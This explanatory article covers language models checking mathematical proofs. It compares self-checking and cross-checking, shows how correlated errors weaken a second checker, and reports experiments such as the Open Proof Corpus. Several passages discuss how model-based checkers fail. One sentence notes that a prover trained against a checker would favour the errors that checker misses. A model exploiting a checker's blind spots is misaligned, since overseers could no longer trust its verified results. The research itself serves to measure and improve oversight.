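# Language models checking mathematical proofs: their own and each other's

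## Proofs, checkers and kinds of checking

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from axioms and established results. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs of research-level theorems. People also use them to check proofs, by giving a model a problem and a purported proof and asking whether the proof is correct. The model that wrote the proof is the prover, and the model that judges it is the checker (papers also call it a judge, verifier or grader).

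The same model can write a proof and check it. This avoids the need for a second model, but whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to miss the mistake when checking. A different model may catch the error, unless developers built the two so similarly that they make the same mistakes. Researchers have had to measure how much the choice of checker matters, and the effect depends partly on how strict the checker is and on the language of the proof.

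### Natural-language proofs and formal proofs

About a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Every entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries. For example, if the list contains both A and "A implies B", the next entry can be B. The last entry is the theorem. Checking such a list takes no judgement, so a clerk who knew no mathematics could do it. But as Nesterov points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), no mathematician seems ever to have submitted an article in that form.

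Mathematicians write natural-language proofs, which mix ordinary prose with formulas. "The sum of two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)" is a complete proof by the usual standards. The reader supplies the facts that every even number is twice some whole number and that a + b is a whole number. Longer proofs omit far more, because they would be unreadable if they included every step. A gap that any competent reader could easily fill looks the same on the page as one that hides a false claim. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, attribute the difficulty of reliably identifying errors in such proofs to ambiguities, implicit assumptions and leaps in reasoning.

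A formal proof closes the gaps by using a language with exact rules, so that a program can check every step. The language that comes up most in current AI work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

`example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`

The part before `:=` is the statement. The part after it invokes a tactic, a small program that tries to construct a proof so the author doesn't have to write out every inference. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, Lean first translates the author's text, with whatever the tactics produced, into a much simpler core language in which every inference is explicit. The result then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks whether each piece obeys the rules of the logic, and accepts or rejects it.

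Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but the kernel examines only their output. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but the Lean manual explains that it does not make the system unsound. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. A reader need only trust the short program that checks the proof, however complex the search that found it. According to *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers, Lean's kernel is small enough for outside developers to write their own version and use it to recheck proofs. Versions already exist in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside the C++ original.

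The kernel checks only the derivation. A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem that the paper announces (its statement fidelity). With a natural-language proof, the checker has to judge the derivation as well.

### An induction that fails at two horses

A well-known false proof illustrates what that judging involves. It goes back to an exercise George Pólya set in 1954, and uses mathematical induction to argue that in any group of n horses, all the horses have the same colour. To prove a claim for every whole number n by induction, one shows that it holds for n = 1 (the base case) and that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1 (the inductive step).

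The base case is true because a single horse has the same colour as itself. For the inductive step, suppose that the claim holds for every group of n horses, and consider a line of n + 1 horses. By assumption, the first n horses share a colour, and so do the last n. Therefore all n + 1 horses have the same colour, and the claim holds for every n.

The reasoning is sound with four horses. The first group contains horses 1, 2 and 3 and the second contains horses 2, 3 and 4, so horses 2 and 3 belong to both, and the two groups must be the same colour. With two horses, the first group contains only horse 1 and the second only horse 2, so nothing connects their colours. The inductive step works for every n from 2 upwards and fails only in going from one horse to two, but that failure leaves the claim unproved for any group of more than one horse. The proof never uses the word "overlap". *All Horses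 are the Same Color*, Harvey Mudd College's version for students, also goes straight from the two groups to the conclusion.

Naik and colleagues examined flawed Olympiad-level proofs that an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, had accepted, and found two kinds of lenient checking. In one, the model repeated the invalid step and endorsed it. In the other, it invented a justification that the proof lacked, then gave the proof credit for it. A checker making the second mistake might write this about the false proof that all horses are the same colour: "The base case is immediate. Each group of n horses has one colour by hypothesis, and because the groups overlap, the colours agree. The proof is correct." The checker added the claim that the groups overlap, which is false when there are only two horses.

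A strict checker's report would name the step and the case: "The argument needs a horse that belongs to both groups. For n = 1 there is none, so the inductive step fails and the proof is incorrect." At the same step, Lean would require a proof that the two groups share a member, and no such proof exists for n = 1. The author could write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but a command that lists a theorem's assumptions would reveal it. Such precautions are routine advice, and Lean's instructions for validating a proof put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code that may be deliberately misleading.

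A checker can also be too strict. The same induction, now starting from two horses, proves the modified claim "if any two horses in a herd have the same colour, then all of them do". The proof may still not mention that the groups overlap, but this omission is harmless because they always do from n = 2 onwards. A checker that rejected the proof for this omission would be rejecting a correct proof, though some examiners might also reject it. How much a proof may leave unstated is partly a matter of convention, and a checker needs instructions about it, much as a human examiner does.

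### Four degrees of separation

Checks by a model differ in how far the checker stands from the prover:

1. The same conversation. The user asks the prover to look over its proof, while the earlier exchange is still part of the model's input.
2. A fresh copy. The same model receives the problem and the proof in a new conversation, with no trace of how the proof came about.
3. Another model of the same family, that is, from the same developer and with shared training data and methods, such as a larger or newer version.
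4. A model from another family.

A check in the same conversation or by a fresh copy is self-checking. A check by any other model is cross-checking.

Studies often don't clearly distinguish a model checking its work in the same conversation from a fresh copy checking it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-verification" for a model that receives a problem and its own answer in a new prompt, which makes it a fresh copy. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), "self-evaluation" likewise means that a model grades its own proofs under the instructions it would get for anyone else's. Lu and colleagues also treat as separate families a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and its post-trained version, which developers have trained further to answer questions. Some of their cross-family pairs therefore come from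 one developer and share most of their training.

Experimental evidence supports treating the conversation and the model as separate factors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the model's own earlier answer or in the user's message, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of successes with errors in the user's message that is lost when the same errors are in the model's own answer. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. A model with that blind spot that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer.

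The planted errors probably make a fresh copy look better at checking than it is. Tsui also took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. Removing the conversation helped, but the models still caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to see the others. If that pattern carries over to proofs, a fresh copy solves the smaller part of the problem, and only a different model has a chance of solving the rest.

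Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews done in the same session with reviews done in a fresh one, though on computer code, technical documents and presentation scripts rather than proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the same session 27.1%, and a second review in the same session 21.7%. The fresh session's advantage over the second review was statistically significant, but its advantage over the single review was not after Song dropped a run whose records could not be verified. A benefit from starting a new session is therefore plausible, but modest on this evidence.

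### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It makes a false acceptance when it judges a wrong proof correct, as in the lenient report on the horses, and a false rejection when it judges a correct proof wrong. The usual labels "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because authors disagree about which outcome counts as "positive". Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for accepting a flawed proof, while *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it for rejecting a valid one.

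Strictness is a matter of both rates together. A checker can bring either down to zero without reading a line, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this when most proofs are wrong, as they are on hard problems. Suppose that a prover writes 100 proofs and that ten of them are correct:

| Checker | False acceptances (of 90 wrong proofs) | False rejections (of 10 correct proofs) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
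|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Reads the proofs | 18 | 1 | 81% | 85% |

The checker that rejects every proof has the highest accuracy, but it is useless because it rejects all ten correct proofs. Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, which ranks the checkers sensibly. Even the checker that reads the proofs accepts 27 of them, of which only nine are correct, so how far one can trust an acceptance depends on the prover as well as the checker.

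Balanced accuracy still gives the two rates equal weight, though often one matters more. Nie and colleagues consider a checker that sorts proofs before human experts read them. In that setting, a false rejection may lose a discovery, while a false acceptance wastes some of an expert's time. They therefore set a low limit on false rejections and aim to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within it. If nobody reads the proofs after the checker, false acceptances are the greater danger, and it would make more sense to limit those.

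### More proofs than readers

Experts take a long time to check even short proofs. For the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written solutions to competition problems, 13 expert judges needed four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs, most of them at high-school level. Pairs of judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs, so the human verdicts used to test model checkers contain some mistakes.

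Research proofs are longer, and few people can read any given one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one of the papers ran to 199 pages and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers had to rely on natural-language text for the rest at that point. Within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

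In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao predicts that AI-generated proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, as mathematics moves from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". By then, the website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to check it. Tao thinks AI tools could save experts' attention by filtering submissions for journals, but he does not believe they can replace human referees.

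DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole enterprise in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that too many unread manuscripts exhaust the attention this process needs. Better checkers would answer only part of this objection, because they could reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach readers but would not give anyone an understanding of the correct ones.

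Models already do some of the reading. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it listed the review status of the whole collection in its files as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take this to mean that no human specialist had checked whether the formal statements matched the original problems.

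## Why a second model may catch what the first misses

A reader who learns that a checker has accepted a proof wants to know how likely the proof is to be correct. The answer depends on three rates. Let p be the share of the prover's proofs that are correct, t the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Correct proofs that pass the check make up a fraction pt of everything the prover writes, and wrong proofs that pass make up (1 − p)f. The reliability of an acceptance is therefore

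P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Every checker accepts 90% of correct proofs (t = 0.9). A model accepts 30% of its own wrong proofs, while a different model accepts 10% of them.

| | Self-checking (f = 0.3) | Cross-checking (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems (p = 0.4) | 67% | 86% |
| Hard problems (p = 0.05) | 14% | 32% |

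On 1,000 hard problems, the prover writes 50 correct proofs and 950 wrong ones. Self-checking and cross-checking by a different model each accept 45 of the correct proofs. Self-checking also accepts 285 wrong proofs, while cross-checking accepts 95. That is two-thirds fewer, but most of the proofs the different model accepts are still wrong. For nine in ten accepted proofs to be correct at this level of difficulty, a checker could accept only about one wrong proof in 190.

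A model might accept more of its own wrong proofs than a different model would, because some of its mistakes recur. A slip, such as a dropped minus sign, may not happen again on a second reading. But a model that has learned a theorem without one of its conditions will probably misapply it both when writing a proof and when checking it. Suppose that 100 wrong proofs include 20 with a recurring mistake and 80 with a slip, and that any checker misses 10 of the slips. The prover then accepts 30 of its own wrong proofs. A different model that makes none of the recurring mistakes accepts 10, and one that shares half of them accepts 20.

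### Adding a second checker

Now suppose that a proof must satisfy two checkers, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, on the hard problems. Before any check, the odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 19. The first acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 9, giving 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. If the second checker errs independently of the first, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 9 again, giving 81 to 19, or 81%. If the two checkers always give the same verdict, the second acceptance adds no information and the probability stays at 32%. However, the independent pair accepts only 81% of correct proofs, while a single checker accepts 90%.

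Real checkers lie somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the cases in between. If two checkers have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a wrong proof is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is what independent checkers would let through, and the second is the extra overlap. Assuming false rejections have the same correlation as false acceptances, the example gives the following results.

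| Correlation of errors | Wrong proofs that both accept | Reliability of a double acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 32% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checkers' errors nearly doubles the number of wrong proofs that both accept, because independent checkers would both accept so few. Most of the value of a second checker therefore depends on how independent its errors are from the first's.

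### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same model again. Its output is partly random, so a new run can give a different verdict. Taking the majority verdict of several runs averages out only the random part of the error, which is often small.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models pick the better of two responses and sampled several votes from each model. Errors in a model's repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. Using three or five votes instead of one barely changed the accuracy. In the worked example, a second vote would raise the reliability of an acceptance from 32% to 33% if the correlation were 0.95.

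Collecting more verdicts from one model cannot help where that model is more likely to be wrong than right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. On eight of them, Claude Opus 5.5 did not settle on the human preference at any number of verdicts tested. The statistics of repeated verdicts are the same for proofs, although validity is a stricter standard than taste in chatbot answers.

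Agreement between runs can also make a wrong answer look safe. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that one model gave to the same graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones get far more such questions right, but higher accuracy does not make the remaining errors less likely to repeat across runs.

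Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied recurring mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer when it always picks its most likely next word, and gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further samples drawn with some randomness. They counted these errors on two sets of short factual questions, using Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their errors.

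Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. Tan and colleagues scored each detection method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. One method, which resembles self-checking, shows the model its answer and asks whether the answer is true. For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, this method scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A method that looks for disagreement between samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, as expected, since the samples don't disagree when an error is self-consistent.

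A second model helped because it often made different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Some of that difference may come from Llama's greater size and knowledge. Tan and colleagues then gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, took the numbers that represent the text inside its network, and trained a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer was right. They combined its score with that of a classifier trained on the first model's internal states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the results were:

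| Second model | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.879 |

A model from another family scored about 0.01 higher than one of similar size from the same family, while moving from a small model to a large one added more than 0.03. Even the 3B models, which are smaller than the model they were checking, helped. The models were checking short facts rather than arguments, and the classifiers needed labelled examples and access to the second model's internals. The experiment therefore shows that a second model can hold information about the first one's recurring mistakes, but not that it would report them if asked for a verdict.

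### How alike the errors of different models are

Measurements from 2026 allow a rough comparison between the same model, a related model and an unrelated one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared errors in final answers across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared errors in the final answers of 15 models on a mixed set of questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of classifier to read 15 open models' verdicts on true and false statements from the models' internal states.

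| Correlation of errors | Same model, repeated | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | – | 0.36–0.42 | 0.26–0.35 |

In Liu's figures, switching to any other model produces the largest drop, and choosing one from another family adds a little more. Chen found a similar contrast among models of about equal accuracy, with errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated samples of the best model and 0.42 between different models. In the worked example, reducing the correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 would raise the reliability of a double acceptance from 39% to 46%, still far below the 81% that independent errors would give.

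Gorbett and colleagues found that the outcome that matters, how often two models accept the same false statement, barely depended on whether the models came from the same family. With one kind of classifier, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a user would gain far more from picking an accurate pair than from picking models from different developers.

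Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, k votes with average correlation ρ carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. For this panel, that is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

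Two models may make the same mistakes, plausibly because they share training data, and this problem may get worse as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Better models aren't necessarily worse checkers, since they make fewer mistakes overall, but a second strong model provides a less independent check than one might expect from a different developer's model.

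Results in mathematics look more favourable. Liu's four models, from four developers, never all gave the same wrong answer in two sets of 30 competition problems, and did so on only 0.4% of a larger set of 500. Their wrong answers usually varied widely, so agreement was strong evidence that an answer was right. This advantage does not carry over fully to proof checking, because a verdict on a proof has only two values, and any two checkers that misjudge a wrong proof will give the same verdict. Different models also sometimes fail on the same open-ended questions. In Chen's larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition-style problems. However, a model that cannot solve a problem may still spot the flaw in someone else's solution, so these failures do not necessarily mean the models would accept wrong proofs.

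*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shared blind spot in mathematics. Three model judges read 720 solutions in which the final answer was right but an intermediate step contained a planted wrong number. They accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of these solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the same solutions without the planted error. A vote among the three would have caught almost none of the errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using models to write and attack proofs in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma shared by the prover and the checker would pass undetected.

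### When the outside checker is weaker

An independent checker helps only if it is also competent. In the first worked example, the prover's acceptance of its own proof tripled the odds that the proof was correct. Acceptance by an outside model that accepts 80% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones would only double them. On the easier problems, replacing self-checking with that model would lower the chance that an accepted proof is correct from 67% to 57%, however different the model's training was from the prover's.

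In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proof writing and checking, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and a weaker model accepted 251 from the same collection. Part of the difference may lie in strictness rather than skill. Still, a user who switched to the weaker model just to have a checker from a second developer would accept many more invalid proofs.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows the trade-off on school mathematics, using scores computed from a second model instead of written verdicts. When OLMo-7B answered and the much more accurate Mistral-7B was the second model, the best cross-model score had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B answered and the second model, Llama-3-8B, was only slightly more accurate, Qwen's own uncertainty did better, at 0.82 against 0.75.

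When models vote, weak ones can also outvote a strong one. Chen tried every trio from the pool of 15 models and found that, on the harder questions, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the full panel on every task. Requiring unanimous acceptance stops lenient checkers from overriding a strict one, but each added checker brings its own false rejections. Experiments that pair provers with checkers can measure this tradeoff, and Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families helped more than self-checking.

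### Verifiers with a guarantee

Theoretical computer science has long had checkers with a proven limit on how often they accept a false claim. A simple one, which Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, tests a claim that multiplying two large matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ whenever r has a 1 in the matching position, which happens half the time. If more entries are wrong, the chance of detection is still at least one half. The probability that a wrong C passes 20 independent rounds is therefore below one in a million.

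Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend the idea by letting the verifier question the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply them to machine learning. Their verifier is an efficient algorithm written by hand, and it must satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can convince the verifier of every correct answer.
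- Soundness: for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

A "Self-Proving" model is trained to give an answer and then convince such a verifier that the answer is correct. If it succeeds on a share β of questions, it must be right on at least a share β − s. Amit and colleagues demonstrated the training on a simple arithmetic task.

In the acceptance formula, soundness guarantees that f is at most s, whichever model is the prover. With s at one in a million, an acceptance on the hard problems would be more than 99.99% reliable. The bound also holds for each wrong answer separately, because the chance of error comes from the verifier's own random choices. Repeating the test with fresh random choices reduces the error because those choices are independent.

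A language model used as a checker has no such bound. Its f is an average measured on a particular collection of wrong proofs, and a model that accepts 10% of them might accept the same 10% on every run. The rate can change when a different prover writes the proofs. It could rise sharply if developers train the prover to satisfy that checker, since training would favour whatever errors the checker misses. Amit and colleagues' soundness condition, by contrast, covers even a prover that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power.

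A verifier of this kind for natural-language proofs would require an exact definition of a correct proof, which only a formal language provides. For derivations in Lean, f is zero unless the kernel has a bug.

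## Experiments on proofs graded by people

Nothing guarantees that a language model will rarely accept wrong natural-language proofs, so researchers have to measure how often it does. The most direct way is to collect proofs written by models, have mathematicians grade them, have language models check the same proofs, and count how often each model's verdict matches the mathematicians'. If the models doing the checking also wrote some of the proofs, the same data show whether they are less accurate when checking their own work.

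### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems. Six models wrote them: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The 13 human graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They saw each proof without the model's name, next to an official solution where one was available, and marked it correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of the seven points at an olympiad. Graders could therefore accept a small slip that was easy to repair, but calling a step trivial when it wasn't was a reason to fail the proof. About 43% of the proofs passed.

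The estimate that a single grader errs on about 5% of proofs comes from the 90.4% agreement between pairs of graders, by solving (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 for the error rate p. This assumes that the two graders err independently, which may be no truer of people than of models. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and errors that one expert misses are probably easy for another to miss too. If so, the true error rate is above 5%.

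To test models as checkers, Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct, and collected five verdicts on each proof from each model. GPT-5's single verdicts matched the human label 89.3% of the time, and the majority of its five verdicts matched 90.8% of the time. A second human grader would have matched the label about as often, although that estimate comes from all the double-graded proofs rather than these 292. Single verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 85.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%, and GPT-4.1's 61.4%, which is below the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof.

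The choice of checker therefore made a difference of up to 28 percentage points. The ranking also depended on the proofs. On 560 proofs of problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, o4-mini's accuracy stayed at 83.8%, while Gemini's fell to 70.9%.

### Four models checking each other

Four of the provers also served as checkers, so Dekoninck and colleagues could break down their accuracy by which model wrote the proof. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, with the published 95% margins. Bold marks results where the checker was a fresh copy of the model that wrote the proof.

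| Prover | Gemini 2.5 Pro as checker | o4-mini as checker | o3 as checker | Qwen3 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4 ± 4.9** | 86.9 ± 4.1 | 85.9 ± 4.2 | 80.0 ± 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 87.1 ± 4.1 | **81.3 ± 4.8** | 84.8 ± 4.4 | 81.9 ± 4.7 |
| o3 | 91.6 ± 3.4 | 83.1 ± 4.6 | **76.9 ± 5.2** | 79.1 ± 5.0 |
| Qwen3 | 80.6 ± 4.9 | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 87.8 ± 4.1 | **84.4 ± 4.5** |

The original table has the labels for both axes in one corner cell, so its rows and columns are easy to confuse. The overall scores show that the columns are the checkers. On the full test set, Gemini was the best of these four checkers and Qwen3 the worst, at 81.8%. The column averages have the same order, from 84.7% for Gemini down to 81.3% for Qwen3, whereas the row averages would make Qwen3 the best.

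On average, the models gave correct verdicts on 80.5% of their own proofs and 84.4% of the others'. These averages are the same whichever axis of the table is the checker. Each of the four models contributes one cell to the first average and six to the second, three as checker and three as prover, so a model that was a poor checker, or whose proofs were hard for every model to check, would lower both averages equally.

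Averaging the cells in two directions shows where the gap comes from:

| Model | Checking its own proofs | Checking the other models' proofs | Other models checking its proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

When models checked proofs written by other models, they did almost equally well whichever of the four models had written them. The proofs by o3 were hard for o3 to check, but on average they were not especially hard for the other models.

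The proofs by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also allow a small comparison between related and unrelated checkers. The model that had written the proof averaged 79.1%, the other OpenAI model 84.0%, and the two models from other developers 84.9%. Almost all of the improvement came from using a different model, and choosing one from another developer added only 0.9 points. This matches the correlations between models' errors on other tasks, but the comparison covers only two provers.

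### What the gap can mean

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. A plausible explanation is that a reasoning model tries out and discards arguments before it answers, so the mistakes left in its finished proof are mostly ones it has already missed. A fresh copy of the model would in effect repeat the same check, while a different model would add a new one.

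Accuracy alone cannot confirm this explanation, because it counts false acceptances and false rejections together. A model that wrongly rejected its own correct proofs would also have low accuracy on its own work, even if it caught every mistake.

Some models' proofs may also be harder to judge, whoever checks them. For example, a checker that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones will be right about 85% of the time on a prover with 60% correct proofs, but only 75% of the time on a prover with 20% correct. If this checker is itself the weaker prover, it will judge its own proofs less accurately than the other's, even if it spots errors equally well in both. However, an equally lenient outside checker would do just as badly on those proofs, and the outside checkers as a group did not find any model's proofs harder than the rest. Individual outside checkers did differ on o3's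 proofs, where Gemini scored 91.6% and Qwen3 79.1%, so differences in strictness may account for part of o3's low score on its own work.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so most wrong proofs looked like confident attempts. The o3 model wrote 109 of the 114. This should have made its proofs easier to judge, because a checker can reject such a solution without finding a mathematical error.

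Not knowing the right solution does not seem to be the main obstacle either. When the checkers received an official solution along with the proof, o3's accuracy over the whole test set rose by 2.8 points and o4-mini's by 1.4, while Gemini's fell by 2.7. None of these changes was statistically significant.

The human labels may also make o4-mini look slightly better as a checker than it is, including on its own proofs. After the first several hundred proofs, the graders saw o4-mini's list of possible problems with each proof. If the list left out an error, a grader may have been more likely to overlook it too, and the label would then agree with o4-mini's verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues compared o4-mini's agreement with the graders before and after they introduced the lists and found no significant difference.

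### How much weight the table can bear

The cells are small, and all 16 percentages are consistent with 62 or 64 proofs per cell and five verdicts per proof. The published margins of error are about what 250 independent observations per cell would give, but a model tends to repeat its verdict on the same proof, so the five verdicts are far from independent. With one independent verdict on each of 64 proofs, the margin would be about ten points, and the true margin is probably closer to ten points than to five.

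At that precision, no single model's gap, including o3's nine points, is clearly different from zero. The overall gap of 3.9 points is better supported because it draws on 254 proofs, each judged by its author and three others. If errors by different checkers on the same proof correlate at about 0.4, which is typical of the measurements on other tasks, the margin on the overall gap is roughly four points. Several of the proofs also address the same problems, which widens the margin a little, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

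Chance is also the simplest explanation for Qwen3, the one model that did better on its own proofs. But in the second table, Qwen3 judged its own proofs about as accurately as the other models judged them, 84.4% against 84.2%, and averaged only 80.3% on the other models' proofs. It may have had trouble following arguments by stronger provers, since Gemini and o4-mini both wrote correct proofs much more often than it did. That would hide any loss of accuracy from checking its own proofs, but 64 proofs are too few to tell.

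Even if the gap is real, self-checking is much better than no checking. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and then choose one. Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. This rose to about 36% when o4-mini judged its proofs one at a time and picked from those it rated best, and to 47% when it compared them in pairs, as in a tournament. A model can apparently compare two of its proofs more reliably than it can judge whether one is correct. The graders in this experiment did not see o4-mini's lists of flaws in the proofs.

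### Evidence from later work

All four models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. A replication would need several current models to write proofs, each of those models to judge all the proofs, and people to grade the proofs independently of the models' verdicts.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions, graded solutions to the 2026 US olympiad. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored the solutions, and people then reviewed every solution by hand. However, the reviewers could read the models' explanations. On two problems, they also assumed that the three models had together found every relevant issue, and focused on whether the grading was consistent. They would probably have overlooked any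 mistake there that all three models missed, so the final grades are a weak test of whether the models miss the same mistakes.

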